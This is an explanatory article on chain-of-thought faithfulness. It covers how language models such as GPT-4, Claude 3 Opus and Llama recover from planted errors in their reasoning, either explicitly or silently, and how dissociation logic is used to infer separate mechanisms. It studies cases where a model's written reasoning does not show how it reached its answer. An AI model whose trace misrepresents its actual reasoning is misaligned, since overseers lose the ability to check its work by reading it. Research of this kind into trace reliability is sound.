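# How language models recover from errors in their chain of thought, and when the text shows it

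## What are faithful and unfaithful recovery from a reasoning error?

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. For an arithmetic word problem, it is typically a series of calculations leading to the result. Models answer many multi-step questions more accurately when they write a trace, and people read traces to check how a model arrived at its answer. A model recovers from an error when it writes a wrong step that would have led to a wrong answer if carried through, but still gives the right answer. In error propagation, the model builds on the wrong step and gives a wrong answer.

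A model recovers explicitly from an error when it writes that something was wrong, and silently when it recovers without mentioning the error. Researchers often call explicit recovery "faithful" and silent recovery "unfaithful", but "faithful" has several meanings in this literature, and a trace can be faithful in one sense and unfaithful in another.

The wrong step may be a natural error, which the model makes while writing, or a planted error, which an experimenter writes into the trace before letting the model continue. With a planted error, the experimenter knows both the correct value and the answer the wrong value would lead to.

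### Why a wrong step can mislead a model, and why it need not

A language model writes one token (a word, or a piece of a word or number) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. If q is the question and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the trace, token xₜ is drawn from the distribution P(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The question and every earlier step are therefore input to each later step.

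The trace is useful because later steps depend on earlier ones. A model can perform only a limited number of sequential operations in one pass through the network, so a longer calculation has to carry its intermediate results through the written tokens. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, calls these tokens a bottleneck ("CoT" is short for chain of thought).

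A model's earlier mistakes can also affect what it writes next. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often stated a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so both models had defended their answers with false claims even though they could recognise most of them as false. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the context already contained wrong answers, which had been picked at random from the options, more than 75% of the models' own wrong answers repeated one of them.

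The effect also builds up over long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's past errors make further errors more likely. Performance improved when the model could see only its most recent turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the same work as showing that self-conditioning disappears in thinking mode, where the model writes a long trace before it answers. Models trained to do this, usually by reinforcement learning or by imitating a model trained that way, are called reasoning models.

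A model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step because its input contains other information. If the error changes a number that also appears in the question, the model can copy the correct number from there. If it changes the result of a calculation, the model has no correct result to copy, but it can redo the calculation because the original numbers are still available. The problem may also have been in its training data, or the model may have produced the answer internally before writing any steps.

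### A worked example

The following problem comes from Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and yogurts cost $5 for 4. How much does Terry spend in 30 days? A correct trace finds that Terry eats 60 yogurts, that 60 / 4 = 15 sets of four, and that 15 sets at $5 each cost $75. Now an experimenter changes 15 to 16, deletes everything after it, and lets the model go on. It could continue in any of these ways:

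| Outcome | Text after "60 / 4 = 16 sets" | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | "16 sets at $5 each cost $80." | $80 |
| Explicit recovery | "That is wrong: 60 / 4 is 15. 15 sets at $5 each cost $75." | $75 |
| Silent recovery | "At $5 a set, the total comes to $75." | $75 |

These continuations are simplified. In the transcript that Yee and colleagues print, the model extended the planted "16" to "16.5 sets" and answered $82.50. This is also propagation, though the model made a new mistake as well.

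The example works as a test only because the answer depends on the changed number. If the experimenter had changed the number of a step in a numbered list, the model could have reached the right answer without recovering from anything. For this reason, Yee and colleagues checked their planted errors by hand.

In a variant of silent recovery, the model might write "15 sets at $5 each cost $75" straight after "16 sets", without comment. Because the text now includes the right value, an attentive reader can see both the contradiction and how to resolve it. In the table's version, nothing in the text explains how the model got from 16 sets to $75.

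### Three meanings of "faithful"

In one sense of the word, used by Yee and colleagues, reasoning is faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. Anyone can check this without access to the model. The explicit recovery meets this standard. The silent recovery in the table does not, because 16 sets at $5 each cost $80, not $75. The propagated trace is a mixed case because $80 follows from 16 sets, but 60 / 4 is 15, not 16.

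Faithfulness can also mean that the answer causally depends on the text. An experimenter tests this by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call a trace load-bearing to the extent that its tokens constrain what comes next. They sort continuations into error propagation, self-correction (the model detects the inconsistency in writing) and silent bypass (the model continues with the correct reasoning as if the planted step were absent). This test reverses the ranking of the yogurt traces. The propagated trace passes despite its wrong answer, because changing 15 to 16 moved the answer from $75 to $80. Both recoveries fail with respect to the planted step, because the answer stayed at $75. The explicit recovery may still depend on its own later sentence, "60 / 4 is 15", but testing that would require editing that sentence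 too.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes causal dependence in terms of the information each part of the text contributes. The trace should reduce uncertainty about the answer, the prompt should add little more once the trace is known, and changing the trace should change the answer. A model that writes 16 by mistake and still answers $75 fails the second requirement, because the information that determines the answer came from outside the trace, most likely straight from the question.

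The oldest of the three meanings concerns what happens inside the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Even the error-free yogurt trace, which is a valid argument, can be unfaithful in this sense. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used features that worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside features that calculated, but when asked how it got the result, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

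In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist argues that causal dependence and accurate reporting can each occur without the other. Suppose the yogurt problem is so easy for a model that it has worked out $75 before it writes anything. The trace may then accurately transcribe that calculation, even though the answer comes directly from the calculation and would stay the same however the text was edited. Conversely, an answer could depend on the text through some hidden code in the wording, in which case the stated reasons would be false.

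To test whether a trace accurately reports the computation behind an answer, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. They may train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the activations, or steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it writes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal concepts active during a trace with those behind the model's direct answer, then removed the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A close match between the two sets did not reliably mean that the shared concepts drove the answer. Behavioural tests establish less: Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, describe their measure as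 behavioural faithfulness, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

Some definitions combine these meanings. Barez and colleagues require that steps be relevant to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on them, that the trace disclose every critical cause (completeness), and that the reasoning be sound. Their example of silent correction is a trace that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13". In their view, it fails on relevance, completeness and soundness, but not necessarily on dependence, since the wrong step can still help the model reach its answer. Soundness fits poorly with the other criteria because a model that actually computed 16 and used it would write an unsound trace that reported its reasoning exactly. They themselves grant that a model can reason incorrectly.

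Whether people can measure faithfulness also depends on how it is defined. Yee and colleagues had people read and label each trace. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because a person who reads an explanation can judge only its plausibility. By that standard, the labels describe the text but don't show what computation produced it. Yee and colleagues' faithful class is also wider than explicit recovery. It includes cases where the model silently restates the right value or redoes the calculation straight after the error, so "15 sets at $5 each cost $75", with no comment, counts as faithful. The terms "explicit" and "silent" assume less, since they describe only whether the text marks the error.

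### Where the experiments came from

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, introduced early terms for describing these errors. They studied multi-digit multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, and drew each solution as a graph in which every node is a value calculated from earlier values. A node has a local error if its inputs are right but the calculation is wrong, as in 60 / 4 = 16. It has a propagation error if the calculation is right but an input is wrong, as in 16 × 5 = 80, where the 16 should be 15. It has a restoration error if a wrong calculation gives the right value, as in 16 × 5 = 75. When the task was multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers in one setting had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation, because training data may contain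 many complete products but few of the intermediate steps.

They also argued that errors must overwhelm a model on long problems. Let ε be the probability of getting a step wrong from a right input, and c the most that the probability of returning to the right value from a wrong one can be. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁),

and as n grows this bound settles at c / (c + ε). Everything turns on c. With an error rate of 1% per step and a recovery rate of 0.1%, long-run accuracy can be no better than about 9%. With a recovery rate of 50% the ceiling is 98%. Dziri and colleagues thought it reasonable to take c as much smaller than ε, because they treated recovery as hitting the right output by chance from a wrong input. A model with the question still in its context has more than chance to go on, so the pessimistic conclusion depends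 on how often models do in fact recover.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues deliberately added errors to traces that a 175-billion-parameter assistant model had written for eight multiple-choice tasks. They had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, let the assistant continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. An unchanged answer suggested post-hoc reasoning, meaning that the conclusion was already fixed when the model wrote the steps. Their summary score, which is higher when mistakes change the answer more often, ranged from 0.52 on algebra word problems, where the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, to 0.07 on easy school science questions, where the model scored 96% with or without a trace. The score depends only on the final answer, so it can't distinguish a model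 that announced the mistake and corrected it from one that ignored it.

Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, used a smaller edit with a clearer expected effect. Gao took correct GPT-4 solutions to grade-school word problems, changed one randomly chosen number by up to 3, deleted the rest of the trace, and had the model regenerate it. A model that strictly followed its own text should nearly always have reached a wrong answer. GPT-4 did not propagate the error in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5, though the samples were small (100 per setting). On problems that GPT-4 solved with a trace but got wrong when it had to answer immediately, it still reached the right answer after 65% of the edits. This limits the simplest explanation for these recoveries, that GPT-4 had the answer all along.

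### From recovery to unfaithfulness, and the gap in the argument

These experiments encouraged the inference that if a model reaches the right answer despite a wrong written step, the answer did not come from the written steps, because the error would have made it wrong, and so the text misreports how the model got there. Arcuschin and colleagues draw this conclusion about restoration errors, writing that the process behind the answer "must differ from the stated reasoning". In their naturally occurring example, GPT-4o was solving a problem about bananas in a basket when it wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y, and two steps later it used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment. Such cases were rare in the unedited traces of the five models they checked, at no more than 0.12% of correct answers on grade-school problems and about 2% on harder ones, and they suspected that the models had seen the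 questions in training.

When recovery is explicit, the first premise of the inference is false. The written steps now include "That is wrong: 60 / 4 is 15", and a reader who follows them all arrives at $75. As Yee and colleagues point out, this recovery is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because the text contains the error, the correction and the route to the answer. It also doesn't prove that the text reports the model's reasoning accurately, since the model could have reached $75 some other way and written the correction to fit.

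The inference is stronger when recovery is silent, because something outside the literal text did contribute to the answer, but that contribution may be quite ordinary. One commenter on Gao's post suggested that the model treats the out-of-place number as a typo and continues with the expected one, as people do when they read. Another pointed out that copying a number takes almost no computation, so a model that recovers from a miscopied figure has done very little outside the text. The banana trace could be a similar slip, since the wrong equation is bad notation and the right one appears two steps later.

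Tests that plant errors can also mark a correct recovery as unfaithful. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist imagines a person whom a machine forces to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and who regains control just in time to name the main language of Paris. The true answer, "French", contradicts the forced words, so a test of causal dependence would mark it as unfaithful and score "Italian" higher. The analogy fits best for easy questions, which the model could have answered without a reasoning trace, but Gao's 65% shows that recovery also happens on problems where GPT-4 did need one.

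An account of the model's reasoning can also be partial without being false. Zaman and Srivastava make this point in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* about traces that leave out the influence of a hint in the prompt. When one measure flags such traces as unfaithful, they often count as faithful under other measures, in some models more than half the time. A silent recovery that ends in the answer $75 can likewise be partial, if the model redoes 60 / 4 internally and writes down only what follows from it, or false, if the written steps played no part in reaching that answer.

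Yee and colleagues labelled the two kinds of recovery separately and asked whether the same change in conditions affects them differently. Psychologists call such a difference a dissociation and use it as evidence that two behaviours have different causes.

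## What did the first experiments on the two kinds of recovery find?

Yee and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 70B. All three came out between March 2023 and April 2024, before reasoning models, and have since been replaced by newer models. An earlier version of the paper gave detailed results, but only for GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In the notes published with their code, Yee and colleagues give the title of the 2024 conference paper as *Faithful and Unfaithful Error Recovery in Chain of Thought*.

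They conclude that conditions which make faithful recovery more frequent make unfaithful recovery less frequent, and vice versa. In the abstract that accompanies the code, they claim only "divergent effects" on the two kinds, which fits their results better. When the planted error was larger, GPT-4 usually behaved as the stronger claim predicts. But in many other comparisons the rates of both kinds of recovery rose or fell together, and in one comparison Claude did the reverse of GPT-4.

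### How the experiment worked

The experiments used four sets of maths word problems: MultiArith (600 problems), ASDiv (2,096), SVAMP (1,000) and GSM8K (1,319). Each model first answered the problems after the prompt "Let's think step by step." Yee and colleagues kept the traces that ended in the right answer and drew 300 of them at random for each model and problem set. They limited each sample to 300 because people had to label the results by hand.

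They then inserted an error into each trace by Gao's method, changing a number by up to 3 in most conditions, and had the same model continue from there. When it finished, they sent a second request containing the whole text followed by the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A script compared the first number in the reply with the right answer. The models always output the most probable next token, so there was little randomness in their text.

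A script also chose which numbers to change. It sometimes picked one that didn't affect the answer, such as the 7 in "horse #7", and it could treat a number as new when it had already appeared in another form, such as 0.7 after 70%. The team checked the edits by hand and removed these errors, which left between 204 and 295 traces in each GPT-4 condition in the earlier version. The check makes this a cleaner test than the one by Lanham and colleagues, who estimated that at least 80% of their model-written mistakes were plausible.

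The errors were planted in correct traces, so the recovery rates apply only to problems the model could already solve. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The team examined a sample of natural errors too.

The test counts only complete recoveries. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, for a total of $400. Yee and colleagues changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places and let the model continue. It calculated Daisy's amount from the wrong number, as $123 + $50 = $173, but then added $100, $125 and $173 to get $398. The model had silently restored Samantha's $125 without correcting Daisy's amount. If it had also used $123 in the sum, it would have answered $396. The experiment scores both answers as failures to recover, so it misses some silent corrections.

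### How people labelled the recoveries

The annotators sorted every recovery into one of five categories, which the team then combined into two classes. The middle column of this table applies the categories to the yogurt problem.

| Category | Possible text after the planted "16 sets" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly identifies the error | "I'm sorry, that's not correct. It is 15 sets, which cost $75." | Faithful |
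| Redoes the calculation without comment | "60 / 4 = 15 sets, which cost $75." | Faithful |
| States the right value without comment | "15 sets at $5 each cost $75." | Faithful |
| Partial hallucination | Some tokens that make no sense, then "$75" | Unfaithful |
| Complete hallucination | "At $5 a set, the total comes to $75." | Unfaithful |

Here, "hallucination" means that the model reaches the right answer but the text does not explain how. The word usually means that a model has made something up.

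Yee and colleagues define faithful recovery in two ways. In the main text, it is recovery in which the model explicitly identifies its error, which would make the behaviours in the second and third rows of the table unfaithful. In the appendix, they count those behaviours as faithful too, on the grounds that they clearly acknowledge the error. The team labelled the traces by the appendix's definition, so all the rates in the paper follow it.

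A recovery can count as faithful even if the model writes nothing about a mistake. In one of the printed transcripts, Josie's 10-acre farm grows 5 tons of grapes per acre, and the team changed the 5 to a 7. The model continued with "5)", so that the text reads "the number of tons per acre (7 5)", and then calculated with 5 tons. This belongs in the faithful class because the model stated the right value. A reader would see that something was wrong with the number, but might well take it for a typing error.

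The detailed tables for GPT-4 split the unfaithful class into its two categories but give only one figure for the faithful class. For example, GPT-4 recovered faithfully from 73% of copying errors on MultiArith, but it may have announced most of those errors or hardly any. The faithful rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model recovered explicitly.

Three undergraduates in science and engineering subjects labelled the traces. They trained together, worked from the same guidelines and divided each batch evenly, which suggests that most traces had only one labeller. They met weekly to review the labels for agreement, but the paper gives no agreement rate. The team had also tried using a language model to label the traces but could not make it accurate enough.

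### A difference in how the models received the error

Programs use GPT-4 and Claude through an API, a service that accepts a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled as the user's or the assistant's. Yee and colleagues put the question in a user message and the edited trace in an assistant message that stopped at the wrong number. The two companies' APIs handle an unfinished assistant message differently.

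Claude treats the supplied text as the beginning of its own reply and continues from where it stops, according to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. OpenAI's service starts a new message instead. An answer in the company's developer forum thread *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions* explains that the service adds an unseen prompt for the assistant and has no method for continuing text that the programmer provides. An answer in another thread, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, agrees, but adds that the original GPT-4 will usually continue the text anyway. These forum answers are not official documentation, but they match the prompt layout in the paper's appendix, where the model's continuation appears as a separate assistant message.

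For GPT-4, the planted error therefore came at the end of a finished message, while Claude had to continue from the middle of a sentence. The start of a new message is a natural place to comment on the previous one. The team's example of explicitly identifying an error, "I'm sorry, that's not correct", reads like the opening of a reply, and Claude would have had to break off mid-sentence to write it. This difference could explain part of the large gap between GPT-4, whose recoveries were mostly faithful, and Claude, whose recoveries on MultiArith were nearly all unfaithful.

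It is harder to explain changes within one model this way, because the message format was the same in every condition. Even so, a model that can easily comment on an error may respond more openly when the error becomes more obvious. It is unclear how Llama fits in, because it ran on a third service, Together AI, and the notes by Yee and colleagues do not specify how that service handled the unfinished message. Nobody can repeat the Claude experiment in the same form on recent models, because Claude 4.6 and later do not support supplied assistant text, as the software company Agno explains in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

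### Small and large errors

In their first experiment, Yee and colleagues made two versions of each edited trace, one with the number raised by 1 and the other with it raised by 101. For example, one version might give 16 sets of yogurts and the other 116, which looks much more suspicious. They expected the larger error to be easier to notice, and so to lead to more recoveries.

GPT-4 behaved as the researchers expected. On ASDiv, it recovered from 75.4% of small errors and 97.4% of large ones. The faithful recovery rate rose from 46.9% with small errors to 86.0% with large ones, while the unfaithful rate fell from 28.5% to 11.4%. Unfaithful recoveries made up about 38% of all recoveries from small errors and about 12% of those from large ones.

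Claude's total recovery rate on MultiArith rose by even more, from 67.4% to 96.5%, but its faithful recovery rate fell from 4.9% to 3.1%. The whole increase came from unfaithful recoveries, which rose from 62.5% of traces to 93.4%. Claude clearly responded to the size of the error, since it recovered far more often when the number was badly wrong, but its text almost never showed how it recovered. With Llama, both kinds of recovery became more frequent.

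Larger errors led to more recoveries in all three models, but the kind of recovery that increased differed between models. As errors got larger, the rate of unfaithful recovery fell in GPT-4 and rose by 31 percentage points in Claude.

GPT-4's results were not entirely consistent either. The earlier version of the paper compared small and large errors at three positions in each of the four problem sets, for 12 comparisons in total. The faithful rate was higher with large errors in all 12. The unfaithful rate was lower with large errors in ten, but it rose from 6.8% to 12.2% in one MultiArith comparison and from 11.4% to 22.7% in one GSM8K comparison. In both of these, the wrong number already appeared twice in the trace.

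In those two cases, GPT-4 had recovered from only 33% and 24% of the small errors, so both kinds of recovery could increase. But it already recovered from about 97% or 98% of small copying errors, so any large increase in faithful recoveries from those errors required a similar decrease in unfaithful ones. This affects how much we can infer about separate mechanisms from the two kinds of recovery moving in opposite directions.

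### Typing errors and a warning

In the second experiment, Yee and colleagues tried to make the models expect mistakes. One method was to replace ten randomly chosen characters in the text before the planted error. They left digits alone, so the reasoning stayed the same but the text looked careless. The other was to change the prompt to "Let's think step by step, being careful to notice and fix any mistakes."

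Typing errors that damaged ten characters of the trace raised Claude's total recovery rate on MultiArith from 69% to 100%. Almost all of these recoveries were unfaithful, in that the text contained almost nothing to explain how Claude reached the right answer.

GPT-4 also recovered more often, but mainly in ways that a reader could follow. Across the 12 combinations of problem set and error position in the earlier version, its faithful rate rose every time. The unfaithful rate fell in nine, stayed the same in one and rose in two. Adding up the figures for all 12 gives the following picture:

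| GPT-4's response | Without typing errors | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful recovery | 47.9% | 63.9% |
| Complete hallucination | 19.3% | 18.6% |
| Partial hallucination | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| No recovery | 27.0% | 17.1% |

The unfaithful rate fell from 25.2% to 19.1%, but nearly all of the drop came from fewer partial hallucinations, in which the model writes something incoherent before it recovers. Complete hallucinations, in which the text leaves the recovery unexplained, were about as common as before. These are closest to what most people would mean by silent recovery. The typing errors also made GPT-4's text more coherent and led it to recover faithfully from errors that it would otherwise have carried through.

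Adding the warning, a single phrase, to the prompt raised Claude's faithful rate from 2.8% to 16.7%. This is the clearest sign that Claude could recover from errors in a way that showed in the text. It also makes it less likely that Claude's low rate in the other conditions reflects an inability to notice the errors.

The warning had a weaker effect on GPT-4, and not always the expected one. Its faithful rate rose in ten of the 12 combinations, but its unfaithful rate rose in eight. Where the wrong number already appeared twice, both rates rose in all four problem sets. On SVAMP, the unfaithful rate rose from 40.2% to 48.0% and the faithful rate only from 13.8% to 15.8%, so most of the extra corrections on that set were ones a reader could not follow. The model was told to notice and fix mistakes, not to report them, so correcting a number without comment arguably follows the instruction.

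### Copied, calculated and repeated errors

The third experiment varied how much evidence the model had for the right value. Yee and colleagues ran it on GPT-4 only in the published version, with three kinds of error:

- A copying error changes a number that has already appeared correctly, in the question or earlier in the trace. Josie's 7 tons of grapes per acre is an example.
- A calculation error changes a number where it first appears, such as the 16 in 60 / 4 = 16, so there is no right value to look up.
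- A propagated calculation error changes the result of a calculation and also the next place where the trace uses that result, as with Samantha's $123. The trace then contains the wrong value twice.

A year earlier, a commenter on *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* had asked for much the same comparison, to see how models respond when only the results of arithmetic change.

The table gives the percentage of traces in which GPT-4 recovered faithfully (F) and unfaithfully (U). The last row combines the four problem sets.

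| Problem set | Copying F | Copying U | Calculation F | Calculation U | Propagated F | Propagated U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 72.5 | 26.8 | 68.4 | 9.3 | 25.4 | 7.1 |
| ASDiv | 66.9 | 30.3 | 52.0 | 22.7 | 16.7 | 36.3 |
| SVAMP | 66.9 | 31.0 | 56.4 | 22.2 | 13.8 | 40.2 |
| GSM8K | 58.1 | 37.0 | 52.4 | 26.4 | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| All four | 66.2 | 31.2 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 recovered from 97% of copying errors, 78% of calculation errors and 41% of propagated errors. The rate of faithful recovery was also highest for copying errors and lowest for propagated errors in every problem set. It fell most sharply when the wrong number appeared a second time, which fits the idea that repetition makes the model more likely to treat a value as correct.

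The unfaithful rate did not always rise when the faithful rate fell. Both rates were lower for calculation errors than for copying errors in all four problem sets. The unfaithful rate was higher for propagated errors than for calculation errors on ASDiv and SVAMP, but lower on MultiArith and GSM8K. Yee and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the earlier version that unfaithful recoveries were more frequent "for more difficult error positions". This is true of only two problem sets, and only when the comparison is with propagated errors.

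The share of recoveries that were faithful did change consistently. Unfaithful recoveries made up 32% of recoveries from copying errors and 26% from calculation errors, but 57% from propagated errors. In more than half of the cases where a wrong value had already appeared twice and GPT-4 still reached the right answer, the text did not show how.

GPT-3.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Across the four problem sets, its faithful recovery rate was 8% for copying errors and 7% for each of the other kinds, while its unfaithful recovery rate fell from 65% for copying errors to 11% for calculation errors and 3% for propagated errors. GPT-3.5 therefore recovered much more often when the right value was available to copy, but almost all of the additional recoveries were unfaithful. In the main text, Yee and colleagues generalise from GPT-4 that evidence for the right value matters more for faithful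 recoveries. They report the conflicting GPT-3.5 results in the appendix.

One plausible explanation is that a weaker model can replace a miscopied number with the right one from the question, but seldom redoes a calculation. If so, GPT-3.5, at least, makes most of its unfaithful recoveries by looking up a number. GPT-4 often recovered when there was no number to look up, so this explanation cannot cover all of its unfaithful recoveries.

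Many later models have also recovered without comment. Jia and Mu classed 45.3% of 21,238 continuations as silent bypass and 26.9% as self-correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases on edited GSM8K problems while the planted error stayed in the trace.

### What the statistical tests compare

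Each edited trace has one of three outcomes: no recovery, faithful recovery or unfaithful recovery. Yee and colleagues analysed them with multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that fall into more than two classes, and allowed for differences between the problem sets. Let p_N, p_F and p_U be the probabilities of the three outcomes, and let x be 0 for a small error and 1 for a large one. In its usual form, the method then estimates

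log(p_F / p_N) = a_F + b_F x

log(p_U / p_N) = a_U + b_U x

where a_F and a_U can differ from one problem set to the next. The numbers b_F and b_U measure how much a large error raises the odds of each kind of recovery, compared with not recovering. To find out whether the two kinds respond differently, one tests whether b_F and b_U are equal. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

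log(p_F / p_U) = (a_F − a_U) + (b_F − b_U) x

so this is a test of whether the ratio of faithful to unfaithful recoveries changes. The ratio can change when the two rates move in opposite directions, but also when both rise or both fall by different proportions. A significant result supports "divergent effects". It does not by itself support the claim that one kind increases as the other decreases.

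GPT-4's results on ASDiv illustrate the difference. With the larger error, the ratio of faithful to unfaithful recoveries rose from 1.6 to 7.5. Unfaithful recoveries fell from 28.5% to 11.4% of traces, but failures to recover fell even faster, from 24.6% to 2.6%. Unfaithful recovery therefore became less common overall but more likely relative to no recovery, with the odds rising from about 1.2 to 4.4.

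For GPT-4, the earlier version reports a significant difference between the two kinds of recovery for the size of the error and for typing errors (p < 0.001 for both). A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were none. Going from copying errors to calculation errors (p < 0.005) or to propagated errors (p < 0.001) also affected the two kinds differently. The test found no significant difference for the warning in the prompt (p = 0.42). The team could not get a model with random effects to work, which might have accounted for the tendency of traces from the same problem to have similar outcomes. The exact p-values therefore deserve less weight than the size of the differences.

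Yee and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a narrower definition of unfaithful recovery that excluded partial hallucinations. The results for the size and position of the error still held, but those for typing errors and the warning were less stable. In the earlier version of the paper, typing errors still affected the two kinds of recovery differently in GPT-4 but had no detectable effect on the rate of unfaithful recovery, as one would expect if typing errors mainly removed partial hallucinations. In the published version, typing errors and the warning still had significantly different effects on the two kinds in Llama (p < 0.05 and p < 0.001, respectively), but neither difference was significant in GPT-4.

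This check moves only one of the two doubtful boundaries. Cases where the model redid the calculation or stated the right value without comment still count as faithful, although they are unfaithful by the definition in the paper's main text. The tests therefore compare recoveries that a reader can follow with those a reader can't, rather than announced recoveries with silent ones.

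## Do the results show two separate mechanisms?

Yee and colleagues conclude that the results show two separate mechanisms, because the same changes in conditions affected the two kinds of recovery differently. They describe one mode of reasoning in which the model's text lets a person follow how it reached its answer, and another in which the model reaches its answer through internal processes that the text does not fully capture.

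A single mechanism can reproduce GPT-4's response to larger errors quite closely. Other results in the same tables rule out the simplest single-mechanism explanation for all three models. But those results could mean that something else also affects whether the text shows the recovery, without the models having a second way of reaching the answer.

### The inference from dissociation

Yee and colleagues took their method from psychology, citing Endel Tulving's 1972 work on memory and Tim Shallice's 1988 book on what brain damage shows about the mind. Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which holds a person's own past experiences, from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. But *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* (Renoult and Rugg, 2020) reports that he argued from the start that the two were interdependent.

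In a single dissociation, damage or an experimental change affects one ability much more than another. This can happen even if both abilities use the same system, because one may demand more of it. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee that prevents a person from running but not from walking.

A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. If the patients differed only in how badly a single reading system was damaged, the one with less damage should have read both kinds of word better. It therefore seems natural to infer that the two kinds of word depend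 on different components, and that each patient had damage to a different one.

A crossed dissociation is a change that improves one measure and worsens another. GPT-4's response to larger errors has this form.

Shallice (1991), in *Precis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, argued that relying on especially clear dissociations could reduce the risk of misleading results, and concluded that much of the mind is modular. But Bullinaria notes that Shallice's own 1988 book lists several systems that can produce dissociations when damaged even though they have no separate modules, including systems with overlapping processing regions.

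### What the critics showed

In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) reproduced the pattern seen in CAV and PW in an artificial neural network that had no separate components for abstract and concrete words. The network learned to convert the letters of 40 words into meanings, and the meanings into sounds. Removing connections near the letter input mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on a meaning, mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because they had more features of meaning.

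Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is largely about whether to call the two damaged places "modules". Bullinaria also warns that small networks can produce double dissociations by accident, because a few units matter too much, and that these accidental dissociations tend to disappear in larger networks.

Malharin and colleagues tested a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meanings and another among the units for meaning. They trained ten versions on 80 words and damaged ten copies of each. Random damage to the same set of connections, those from letters to meanings, left some copies worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete words, at every level of damage. However, they counted any disproportionate impairment as a dissociation, which makes the pattern easier to find.

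Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, made a more general objection. They argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and looked for a pattern that it could not produce. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, set out the reasoning formally. Let p be the level of the only process, and let two measures depend on it:

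t₁ = g₁(p), t₂ = g₂(p)

Suppose each measure either always rises or always falls as p rises. Then the two measures must always move together or always move in opposite directions. If they move together under one change and in opposite directions under another, a single process can't explain both results. Dunn and Kirsner called this pattern a reversed association. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) illustrates that three conditions are enough to show it.

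A crossed dissociation alone is weaker evidence, because one measure might rise with p while the other falls. But Kadlec and van Rooij point out that if both measures are known to rise with p, one crossed dissociation is enough to rule out a single-process explanation. They also show that a reversed association does not prove that two processes are independent. If one process weakens whenever the other strengthens, a measure that depends on both may first rise and then fall.

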